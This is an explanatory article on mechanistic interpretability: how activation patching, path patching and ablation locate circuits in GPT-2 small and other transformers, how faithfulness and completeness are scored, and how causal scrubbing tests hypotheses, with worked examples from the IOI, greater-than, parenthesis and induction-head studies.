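# Automated circuit discovery and the automatic testing of interpretability hypotheses

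## Circuits, patching and interpretability hypotheses

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design the training procedure, but training produces the computation, and the finished network is a large set of numbers with no explanation of what they do. Researchers reverse-engineer the network by picking something it can do, looking for the internal parts responsible, and trying to state what each part contributes. Automated circuit discovery uses an algorithm to search for those parts. In automatic hypothesis testing, a researcher states precisely how they think the network works, and a program runs experiments that could prove them wrong.

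Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and much of it studies GPT-2 small, a small transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. The favourite test case is a simple task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small gets this right 92% of the time on the test set that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built in *MIB* to compare interpretability methods.

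### A transformer as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. Between input and output, each token position has a long vector of numbers, which starts as a representation of the token itself and changes from layer to layer. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which then transforms the vector at each position separately.

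What makes the arrangement tractable is that the components only ever add. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running vector as a "residual stream", a shared channel which does no processing of its own. Every head and every MLP layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. After L layers the stream therefore holds

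stream after layer L = token embedding + sum of all attention outputs up to L + sum of all MLP outputs up to L

A head in layer 9 reads a sum that still includes the output of a head in layer 2, unless something in between has cancelled it. The two heads are therefore directly connected, despite the six layers between them. Elhage and colleagues call the strength of such a connection a "virtual weight" and calculate it by multiplying the earlier component's output weights by the later one's input weights. This description omits a normalisation step that rescales the residual stream before each component reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that step into the neighbouring weights and ignore the rest.

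This gives the model's computational graph, in which each component is a node and an edge carries its output to the input of every later component. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, which makes 156 components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Their total gives each head three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together determine which tokens the head reads from, and a value, which determines what it copies. With a single input per head, the same network would have 11,611 edges. The graph therefore depends partly on the researcher's choices, and it can be drawn more finely still, with a node for each neuron, each token position or each feature (a direction in the model's activations, found by a trained dictionary, that tends to represent one recognisable thing).

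A circuit is the subgraph that, according to a researcher or algorithm, produces a given behaviour. Hanna and colleagues define it as the *minimal* subgraph that behaves like the whole model on the task. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that researchers typically check only that the components they found are sufficient, and don't claim to have found the smallest such set.

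### Patching and ablation

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing it and observing the output. In the basic technique, activation patching, they run the model on one input while replacing an internal value with the value it took on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations, the values its components output. It then processes "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token position with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. If the answer doesn't change, the information was elsewhere. A real experiment repeats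 this over many layers, positions and prompt pairs.

Usually one prompt, called clean, elicits the behaviour, and the other, called corrupted, is a matched prompt that lacks the information the behaviour needs. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", and the model then assigns "Mary" and "John" about equal probability.

Patching results reflect only the differences between two prompts, so they depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's Colosseum example, patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that process the landmark and recall its location. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt identifies the components that track language, but may miss those that recall the fact, since both prompts use them. Mueller and colleagues make the stronger claim that the corrupted input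 largely defines the task.

The results of patching also depend on its direction. A researcher can copy clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, or copy corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks it, which they call noising. Denoising shows that a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising shows that it is necessary for keeping it. The two methods can identify different components. Suppose component C produces the right answer only when A and B both supply the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the answer, so noising finds both, but denoising only one of them has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two signals, noising A or B alone has no effect because the other still supplies the signal, and only denoising reveals that they matter.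 Transformers contain both arrangements, since some heads depend on earlier heads and some backup heads take over when the usual one fails. A sweep in a single direction can therefore miss components that contribute to the behaviour.

Patching a component changes what all later components receive from it. Path patching replaces only what one component sends to one other component, so it tests a single edge.

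Ablation is the general name for removing a part's information. There are three common ways:

- **Zero ablation** sets the part's output to zero.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over a dataset.
- **Resampling ablation** substitutes the part's output on a different input, either a random one or a matched corrupted prompt.

Many circuit researchers prefer resampling, because the rest of the network then receives a value of a kind it would meet in normal running.

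### Measuring the effect

Patching can restore or break a behaviour to different degrees, so every experiment needs a metric. For tasks with clear right and wrong answers, the usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 16.6 and "John" 13.0, the difference is 3.6, which corresponds to odds of about 37 to 1 in favour of "Mary". A component that only makes *some* name more likely to come next raises both logits, so its effect cancels out. The logit difference also suits the additive residual stream, because a component can add a fixed amount to it largely regardless of what the other components do. Probabilities are less suitable because, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where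 it started.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises both when a patch raises the right answer's logit and when it only lowers the wrong answer's. It therefore helps to examine the two logits separately.

The main alternative is KL divergence, which compares whole distributions over the next token. For the full model's probabilities P and the altered model's probabilities Q, it is

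KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t))

KL divergence equals zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. It doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison, so it can be used on any task. Some heads consistently push against the right answer, and a circuit that omits them can score better than the full model on logit difference. KL divergence penalizes this mismatch, but it also penalizes changes in the output that are unrelated to the task.

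With a measure in hand, researchers can score a whole circuit. In the procedure of Hanna and colleagues, the model runs on the clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. Each node v then receives

input to v = sum over edges from u to v of [ i × z(u) + (1 − i) × z′(u) ]

where i is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest, z(u) is what node u puts out in the current run, and z′(u) is what it put out on the corrupted prompt. With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary clean run. With none, it is the corrupted run. Those two cases fix the ends of the scale for faithfulness:

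faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

Here m is the chosen measure, usually the logit difference. If the clean value is 3.6, as above, the corrupted run gives 0.1 and the circuit alone gives 2.9, then faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.1) / (3.6 − 0.1) = 0.8. This means the circuit recovers 80% of the gap between a model with the relevant information and one without it. Hanna and colleagues aimed for a faithfulness of at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the 32,491 edges, or a few hundred.

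The faithfulness score is not limited to values between 0 and 1. For example, if the circuit omits the heads that work against the answer and reaches 4.3, its faithfulness is 1.2. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that scores of this form can also fall below zero, and can become very large in magnitude when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ.

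### From a behaviour to an explanation

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reviewed several circuits that had been worked out by hand and found that the researchers had followed much the same routine. One of their examples is a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model completes the year with a number above 17, such as "18" or "19".

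Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out, and a measure. For the war sentences, the measure was the probability on valid end years minus the probability on invalid ones, and the corrupted prompts were similar sentences that gave the model no reason to favour later years. Researchers then choose the graph's level of detail, such as heads and MLP layers, or single neurons. Finally, they run a long series of patching experiments to remove the parts of the graph that the behaviour doesn't need. They typically start at the output, find which incoming edges matter, move to the components at the other end of those edges, and repeat. In the war study, this traced the comparison to late MLP layers, and from there to earlier components, including attention heads, that pick out the numbers in the years.

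The remaining graph shows how the components are connected, but the researchers still have to explain what they do. In this case, early components respond to the "17" and later ones raise the logits of larger numbers. Often the explanation is unsatisfactory, and the researchers repeat the process with slightly different prompts or a finer graph.

Conmy and colleagues automated the pruning step with an algorithm called ACDC and left the other steps to people. The last step, explaining what each component does, is the hardest to automate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls it "less formulaic" than the others: researchers guess a component's function by intuition, design a custom experiment to check the guess, and repeat until they are satisfied. Papers rarely show this process, so readers see the final description but have little idea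 how many others the researchers tried first.

### Two kinds of claim, two jobs

The routine produces claims about which parts matter (localisation) and claims about what those parts compute (explanation). It is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for the other. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that tools increasingly handle localisation, while explanation remains largely manual.

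Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show the difference between finding that a component matters and finding what it does. In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the pair and raises the logit of "Prize". If an experimenter corrupts the prompt with random words and patches, both the head and the neuron turn out to matter. This doesn't show whether the head carries "Nobel", both words, or something else that happens to vary with them. To test whether it carries only "Nobel", the experimenter can feed the path through the head with activations from prompts that keep "Nobel" but replace "Peace" with a random word. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still predict "Prize". A hypothesis about function therefore implies which replacements should be harmless,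 and an experiment can prove it wrong. The method called causal scrubbing essentially tests hypotheses this way.

In this research, a hypothesis is a precise claim of either kind. Proposing a hypothesis and checking it are separate tasks, though patching is used for both. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two uses exploratory and confirmatory. Exploratory patching usually replaces one component at a time, on prompts that differ in one narrow respect, to get an idea of which components are involved. Confirmatory patching replaces many components at once, typically all those that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis, on prompts that vary in every respect the hypothesis covers, to test whether the behaviour persists.

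The separation matters more when an algorithm does the searching. A search that keeps whichever edges preserve the output on a given set of prompts will, almost by construction, return a subgraph that does well on those prompts, so the subgraph has to be tested on new ones. Mueller and colleagues therefore let users search for an IOI circuit on one set of sentences and score it on a hidden set with names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

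Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the case for automated testing in *Causal Scrubbing*, the proposal that introduced the method of that name. It argued that because each study checked its findings in its own ad hoc way, readers had to understand both the interpretation and the behaviour it explained in depth, then judge the result for themselves. This is slow for a small model with an obvious behaviour, and the problem gets much worse with large models, subtle effects or more researchers whose work needs checking. Redwood Research wanted an equivalent of property-based testing in software, where a programmer states a rule that the code should always obey and a tool generates inputs to try to break it.

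Another problem besides scale is that competent people can get different answers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) showed experimentally that changing the measure or the corruption method can change what a patching study appears to find. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a sample ten-step checklist for auditing a single patching experiment. A program could do several of the steps without help, such as reproducing a subset of the results or repeating the analysis with other measures, corruptions and random seeds. Other steps still need a person's judgment, such as checking whether the measure fits the hypothesis or whether the patched parts match the causal claim.

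Before a hypothesis can be tested automatically, the researcher must also put it in a form that a program can check. A claim like "This head moves names around" is not yet in that form. Redwood Research requires a graph of the model's computation, a second, simpler graph that a person can read, and a mapping that pairs each node of the simple graph with a part of the model.

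## How a hypothesis is built by hand, and what it costs

The IOI circuit shows how much work a hand-built hypothesis takes. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences, from input to output. They knew of no earlier attempt to explain a language model's behavior in as much detail. They arrived at a short algorithm: find the names in the sentence, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Showing which parts of the network carry out these steps took much longer than describing them.

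### The prompts

The team wrote 15 sentence templates, used each with the first two names in either order, and filled them from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Every filler word is a single token, so that positions line up across sentences. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, and it gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

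The corrupted prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". They are still grammatical, but no name repeats, so there is no single right answer. The team knocked out a head at a given token position by mean ablation, replacing its output there with the average over three-name sentences from the same template.

### Tracing back from the output

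The team worked backwards from the logits with path patching, which they introduced in this study. It measures how much one head (the sender) matters through its direct connection to something later (the receiver):

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and store all the activations.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with the sender's output swapped for its three-name value. Hold every other head at its stored IOI value, so the change can't travel through them, but let the MLP layers recompute.
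3. Record what the receiver would now take in.
4. Run the IOI sentence one last time, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

The fall in logit difference, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs, is the importance of that path.

With the logits as the receiver, a few late heads stood out. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Wang and colleagues then looked at attention patterns, the weights that show how much attention a head gives each token. The first three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To check, the team took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and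 looked for the name among the top five predicted tokens. The name appeared over 95% of the time for each of the three heads, which the team called name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The team next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They ran a second sweep with the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affected those queries. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The team called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

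They could be steering attention away from the name "John" or away from the place where it first appeared. To separate the two, the team built six sets of sentences in which the name signal was original, random or inverted and the position signal was original or inverted, then patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each. Inverting position alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Randomising the name alone only took it to 2.45. A simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

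logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal has a value of 1 when it is original and −1 when it is inverted, and the name signal has a value of 0 when it is random. So the heads mostly pass on a pointer to a place in the sentence and, to a lesser extent, the name.

Further sweeps traced that pointer to heads active at the second "John". Some of these attend directly to the first "John". Others, called induction heads, attend to the word after the first "John", and they depend on earlier heads that store at each token's position which token came before it.

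Then came a surprise. To make sure they had found every name mover, the team knocked out all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over. The team kept eight of these as backups, using a cut-off that they described as arbitrary. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Where it reads | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | The first "John", from the word after it | A mark on that word that "John" came before it |
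| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The first "John", from the second | That the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The word after the first "John", from the second "John" | The same two facts, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The second "John", from the end | A signal to the name movers to avoid the first "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "Mary", from the end | "Mary", to the output |
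| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Names, from the end | A push against the name it reads |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies; half behave like name movers | A name, mainly when the name movers are out |

### How the circuit did on its authors' own tests

The first of Wang and colleagues' three criteria was faithfulness. With everything else knocked out, the 26 heads came within 0.46 of the model's average logit difference of 3.56, keeping 87% of its performance.

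A circuit can pass that test and still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them. Either would look perfectly faithful alone. Completeness therefore asks whether the circuit and the model still match after losing the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this quantity should be small:

incompleteness = | F(circuit without K) − F(model without K) |

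F is the average logit difference. Since 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, the team tested only a sample of them. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. A greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to make the score as large as possible, found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

Minimality requires that each head affect the circuit's performance once some set of other heads is removed. Every head passed, but some only just. Restoring S-inhibition head 8.10 to a circuit without any other S-inhibition heads raises the logit difference from 0.24 to 1.01, while restoring the weakest backup heads raises it from 0.41 to 0.45.

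The most worrying result comes from a comparison with a deliberately naive circuit of 13 heads. It left out the backup heads and the negative heads, which push against the correct answer, and kept only the clearest members of the other classes. On faithfulness, it came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, because finding backup or negative heads does not improve a circuit's faithfulness score. Random and class-by-class knockouts showed that the naive circuit was less complete, but both circuits failed about equally badly under the greedy search.

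One prediction from the explanation held up. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. The team conceded that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

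The explanation still had large gaps. Nobody had explained why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and the circuit contains no MLP layers, even though knocking out every MLP layer after the first drives the logit difference down to −1.1. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also criticizes the omission of MLPs and notes that the circuit's units are whole attention heads, each with 64 channels. Causal scrubbing, which tests paths and not just heads, later gave the circuit a score much lower than 87%.

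### Two more circuits built by hand

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), the study of war dates described earlier, followed the same steps with better tools. Its prompts combine 120 nouns for things that last, such as wars and pilgrimages, with start years that GPT-2 splits into two tokens. The corrupted prompts change the last two digits of the start year to "01". In the circuit, seven attention heads pass the start year to the late MLP layers, 8 to 11. The model kept 89.5% of its score when only the circuit's paths received normal input, and it favoured invalid years when only the circuit was corrupted.

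It was easier to find out what the parts do than how they do it. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of years above the start year. The ten most important neurons in layer 10 roughly make the comparison together, though no single neuron does. The years also lie in order in the activations, but removing the directions that held this order barely changed the model's performance, even though the order had looked like an obvious basis for the comparison.

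Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak's Docstring circuit, also from 2023, is in a small four-layer transformer with no MLPs. The model reads a Python function and predicts the next argument name in its documentation. Heimersheim and Janiak proposed specific edges between heads but, according to Conmy and colleagues, had no software for editing individual edges, so they could only test the set of eight heads with all the connections among them. *Docstring official*, a later re-implementation, had to fill in some token positions that the original left unspecified.

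Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the proposed circuit with 37 edges and ran the missing test. The full model's average logit difference is 0.48. The eight heads with all their connections score −0.62, and the 37 edges score −1.6, so on average the proposed circuit gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one. The choice of heads may well be right, but the proposed connections were a guess that nobody had been able to check.

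The IOI diagram had a related problem because it draws arrows between classes of heads rather than individual heads. To turn it into a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next and included the MLP layers, which gave 1,041 edges. Other readers could reasonably have produced a different list.

### A model 600 times larger

GPT-2 small has about 117 million parameters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, which the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family can't do.

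Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a single run gives each one's direct contribution to the logits, without patching them one at a time. The team used this to identify the last stage of the circuit, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) that account for 80% of the positive direct effect. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. The team did only preliminary work on the earlier parts of the circuit that feed this stage, and described the rest as "still undiscovered".

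Explaining what the heads do was harder. One group of heads attends to the correct letter, and the team guessed that these heads pick out "the Nth item in a list". If so, replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters should make no difference. With random letters, however, the simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the heads use both something general about lists and something specific to those four letters. The team also tried to write the behaviour as pseudocode, but readable names weren't accurate enough to predict what the heads do on unusual inputs.

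Lieberum and colleagues called manual circuit work "very labor intensive" and urged others to automate it. How much the labour grows with model size may depend on the task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that larger models tend to have larger circuits, but that the algorithms and types of component tend to carry over. Localising a circuit would therefore take more work in a larger model, but researchers could reuse some of the explanation.

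### Where the time goes

Few published figures show how much labour this work takes. The IOI paper has five authors, Greater-Than three, Docstring two and the Chinchilla study seven, but author counts are a poor guide to labour. For example, one person did most of the Chinchilla experiments, while another extensively rebuilt the code to run on large models. The Greater-Than work came out of REMIX, a programme that Redwood Research planned mainly for December and January, and the paper appeared the following May. These dates show roughly how long the project took, but not how many hours people worked. Redwood Research warned applicants that the mechanisms they would study are "often surprisingly complex".

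Choosing contrasting prompts is one step that needs people, because the prompts are easy to get subtly wrong. The IOI team at first took its knockout averages over ordinary IOI sentences, which all repeat a name. The averages therefore still carried the information that some name was repeated, and knocking out the heads that detect repeats seemed to do very little. The team had to choose different sentences to average over before it could see that those heads mattered.

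Patching requires by far the most runs. One IOI sweep over 144 heads and 200 sentence pairs needs more than 57,000 forward passes, and the team ran a new sweep for each receiver. A computer can run the sweeps once someone has chosen the receiver and decided how large an effect must be to count. Conmy and colleagues identified patching as the time-consuming step.

Identifying what a head does nearly always takes a new experiment. The copying test for name movers doesn't work for S-inhibition heads, which needed six sets of sentences of their own. The IOI paper omits further checks on what the duplicate token and induction heads do "due to time constraints".

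After any of these results, the researchers may have to return to an earlier step, as they did after finding the backup heads. They could have done so again after the greedy search, which found sets of heads that mix several classes and have no obvious interpretation. The team left those sets for future work, and the circuit still failed its hardest test.

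## Causal scrubbing, a test derived from the hypothesis itself

Wang and colleagues had to design a new experiment for almost every claim they made about the IOI circuit. With causal scrubbing, researchers write down the hypothesis and an algorithm derives the experiment from it. As in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, a claim about what a part computes implies that certain replacements are harmless. The algorithm makes as many of these replacements at once as the hypothesis permits, then measures how well the model performs. If the hypothesis is right, performance shouldn't change.

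### What a hypothesis consists of

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, define a hypothesis as three objects:

- G is a computational graph of the model, including the calculation of its loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) on each example.
- I, the interpretation, is a simpler graph whose nodes compute things a person can name, such as "is the first number greater than 3?"
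- c, the correspondence, gives each node of I a partner in G.

No two nodes of I may share a partner, and if one node feeds another in I, their partners must be connected in the same way in G. Under the hypothesis, any part of G without a partner is irrelevant to the behaviour. The behaviour is an average over a dataset, usually of the model's loss.

The correspondence only pairs nodes and has no rule for translating an activation into "yes" or "no". This makes causal scrubbing a weaker test than it might appear, because it checks only that two inputs with the same value at a node of I are interchangeable at its partner in G.

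Researchers may redraw G in any way that keeps its output the same on every input. They can split the residual stream into one term per attention head, or copy a head that feeds two paths so that each copy can have its own role. They can also write a head's output as a predicted value plus an error, then claim that only the predicted value matters. This last change is useful when the feature is a quantity rather than a category, as in the claim "this head encodes the proportion of open parentheses".

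### The algorithm

A hypothesis permits two sorts of replacement. If a part has a partner in I, the algorithm may replace its activation with the one from any input on which the partner has the same value. If it has no partner, an activation from any input in the dataset will do. To compute the activation for a node n of I on an input x, the algorithm works backwards through the graph:

1. If n is the input node, return x.
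2. Draw one random input r from the dataset.
3. Look at each part of the model that feeds n's partner. If that part is the partner of a node p that feeds n in I, draw a random input x′ on which p has the same value as it has on x, and start again from step 1 with p and x′. Otherwise, use the part's ordinary activation on r.
4. Compute the output of n's partner from these activations.

The procedure starts at the output with a random reference input, whose label determines the score. The scrubbed loss is the average score over many reference inputs.

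Causal scrubbing samples inputs separately for each path through the interpretation, so different parts of the model process different inputs. This is equivalent to unrolling the graph into a tree in which each path has its own copy of the input. In one of Redwood Research's experiments, a single output combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

Step 2 uses one random input for all the irrelevant parts that feed a given node. If each part had its own randomly sampled input, the result would depend on how the graph was drawn, since an attention layer could be drawn as one node or eight. The choice still affects what a hypothesis must explain to pass the test, because sampling more inputs independently breaks more correlations.

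### A worked example

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a model that takes three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, and answers whether z1 > 3 or z2 > 3. Part A checks z1, part B checks z2, part C processes z3, and part D combines them into an answer. Suppose the dataset has only four inputs and the model gets all of them right:

| Input | A: z1 > 3? | B: z2 > 3? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
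| (5, 6, 7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (8, 0, 4) | Yes | No | Yes |
| (1, 9, 2) | No | Yes | Yes |
| (2, 3, 8) | No | No | No |

Take the error rate as the loss. The unaltered model has a loss of 0. If someone shuffled its answers among the inputs, an answer and a label would each be "yes" three-quarters of the time, independently of each other, so they would disagree with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. These two numbers fix the scale for the method's score:

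loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − model's loss)

The first hypothesis to test is the true one, in which A and B do the two checks, D combines them and C is irrelevant. The reference input is (5, 6, 7), and its answer is "yes". For D, the algorithm draws any input whose answer is "yes", say (8, 0, 4). It must then take A's activation from an input with z1 above 3, such as (5, 6, 7), and B's from an input with z2 at or below 3, such as (2, 3, 8). C's activation can come from any input. D receives "yes" from A and "no" from B, and still answers "yes". Every permitted draw gives the right answer, so the scrubbed loss is 0 and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

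Now suppose a researcher claims that only z1 matters. B no longer corresponds to anything in the hypothesis, so its activation comes from a random input and is "yes" half the time. This does not affect the model's answer when z1 is above 3. For the other two inputs, the answer depends entirely on the random value of B, so it is wrong half the time. The scrubbed loss is 0.25, and the hypothesis recovers (0.375 − 0.25) / 0.375 = 33%.

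A subtler mistake produces a smaller loss. Suppose the researcher claims that A checks whether z1 > 6. This interpretation still gives the correct answer on all four inputs, so comparing its answers with the model's would not expose the mistake, but scrubbing does. When the reference input is (2, 3, 8), the algorithm may take A's activation from (5, 6, 7), because neither input has z1 above 6. The real A outputs "yes" on (5, 6, 7), so the model gives the wrong answer. This draw happens a third of the time for one of the four inputs, so the scrubbed loss is 1/12 and the hypothesis recovers 78%.

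Redwood Research warns against reading the score as a fraction. Like faithfulness, it can go above 100% or below zero. Its zero point is the model's performance when its answers are shuffled across inputs. Shuffling makes a confident model confidently wrong, which is much worse than the cautious guesses of a model with no information about the input. Redwood Research chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does.

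### Why the replacements come from other inputs

Causal scrubbing uses resampling ablation throughout because of what researchers usually mean when they say that a part "doesn't matter". They mean that the behaviour may depend on the part's output having its normal size and spread, but not on any information in it about the current input. Replacing the output with the part's activation on a random input keeps the size and spread and removes the information. The stronger claim, that the model never uses the output, would imply that even enormous numbers could replace it without effect, but that replacement would break most real models.

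Zero and mean ablation change more than that. A part that always outputs either 5 or −5 has a mean of 0, a value that later layers have never received from it. Their response to this value is arbitrary, so the ablation can improve or worsen performance. For example, suppose a model predicts larger numbers whenever an irrelevant part's output is set to its mean. Mean ablation will make the part look useful on data where the model's predictions are already too high, and harmful on data where they are too low.

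Replacing a module's output with a constant can also hide the module's importance. Redwood Research imagines a model that normally relies on modules M1 and M2 but uses M3 instead whenever M2 outputs zero. The model learned this fallback because training randomly switched modules off. Zero ablation of M2 triggers the fallback, and the model performs almost as well as before, so M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling replaces M2's output with a plausible but wrong value, so the fallback stays off and performance drops. The IOI circuit's backup heads suggest that such fallbacks also occur in practice.

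### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research first tried causal scrubbing on a tiny transformer, with three layers of two heads each, that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The team had already studied this model by hand and believed that it checked whether the string contains equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and whether the nesting depth ever goes below zero when the string is read from right to left. They attributed the first check to heads 1.0 and 2.0 and the second to head 2.1.

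| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the counts, and head 2.1 checks the depth | 0.52 | 88% |
| Basic version: heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% |
| Basic version, plus how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| Basic version, plus how head 2.1 checks each position | 0.68 | 84% |
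| Basic version with both additions | 1.22 | 72% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because specific claims permit more replacements, often several layers deep, and each small inaccuracy has more chances to lower the score. Head 2.1 is especially sensitive because a sign of negative depth at any one position is enough to make it signal "unbalanced". When the algorithm draws the head's input at each position from a different string, one misleading draw out of 40 can change the answer.

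The improvement from 88% to 93% is troubling because it depended on the team's earlier finding that the model treats strings starting with ")" differently. They could not have learned from the 88% score alone that they had the wrong feature.

The 72% also makes the explanation look better than it is, because it doesn't show that the scrubbed model has a higher loss than a constant guess. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.573, less than half the scrubbed model's. The explanation still has some value, because the scrubbed model's loss is high partly due to its confidence when it makes mistakes. Lowering that confidence would probably bring the loss well below that of the constant guess.

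### Induction heads

The second test concerned induction heads, which also appear in the IOI circuit and which researchers thought they understood. If a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head attends to the token that followed "urs" the first time and predicts "ley". In the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came before it, and the induction head attends to the position where that recorded token matches the current one.

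*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, from Redwood Research, studied a small language model with two layers of attention and no MLPs, using text ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the team fed the two induction heads a different text. The team scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered. A score of zero therefore means a model without working induction heads, which is a much less extreme baseline than shuffled answers.

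They split the standard account into separate claims about the induction heads' queries, keys and values. The queries and values should depend only on the token itself, and the keys only on the previous-token head. Each claim did better alone than all three did together:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
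| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces that exemption with a claim about three of the heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the separate scores. For the standard account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. Three claims that each look tolerable can therefore make a poor explanation together, and testing them one at a time would miss this.

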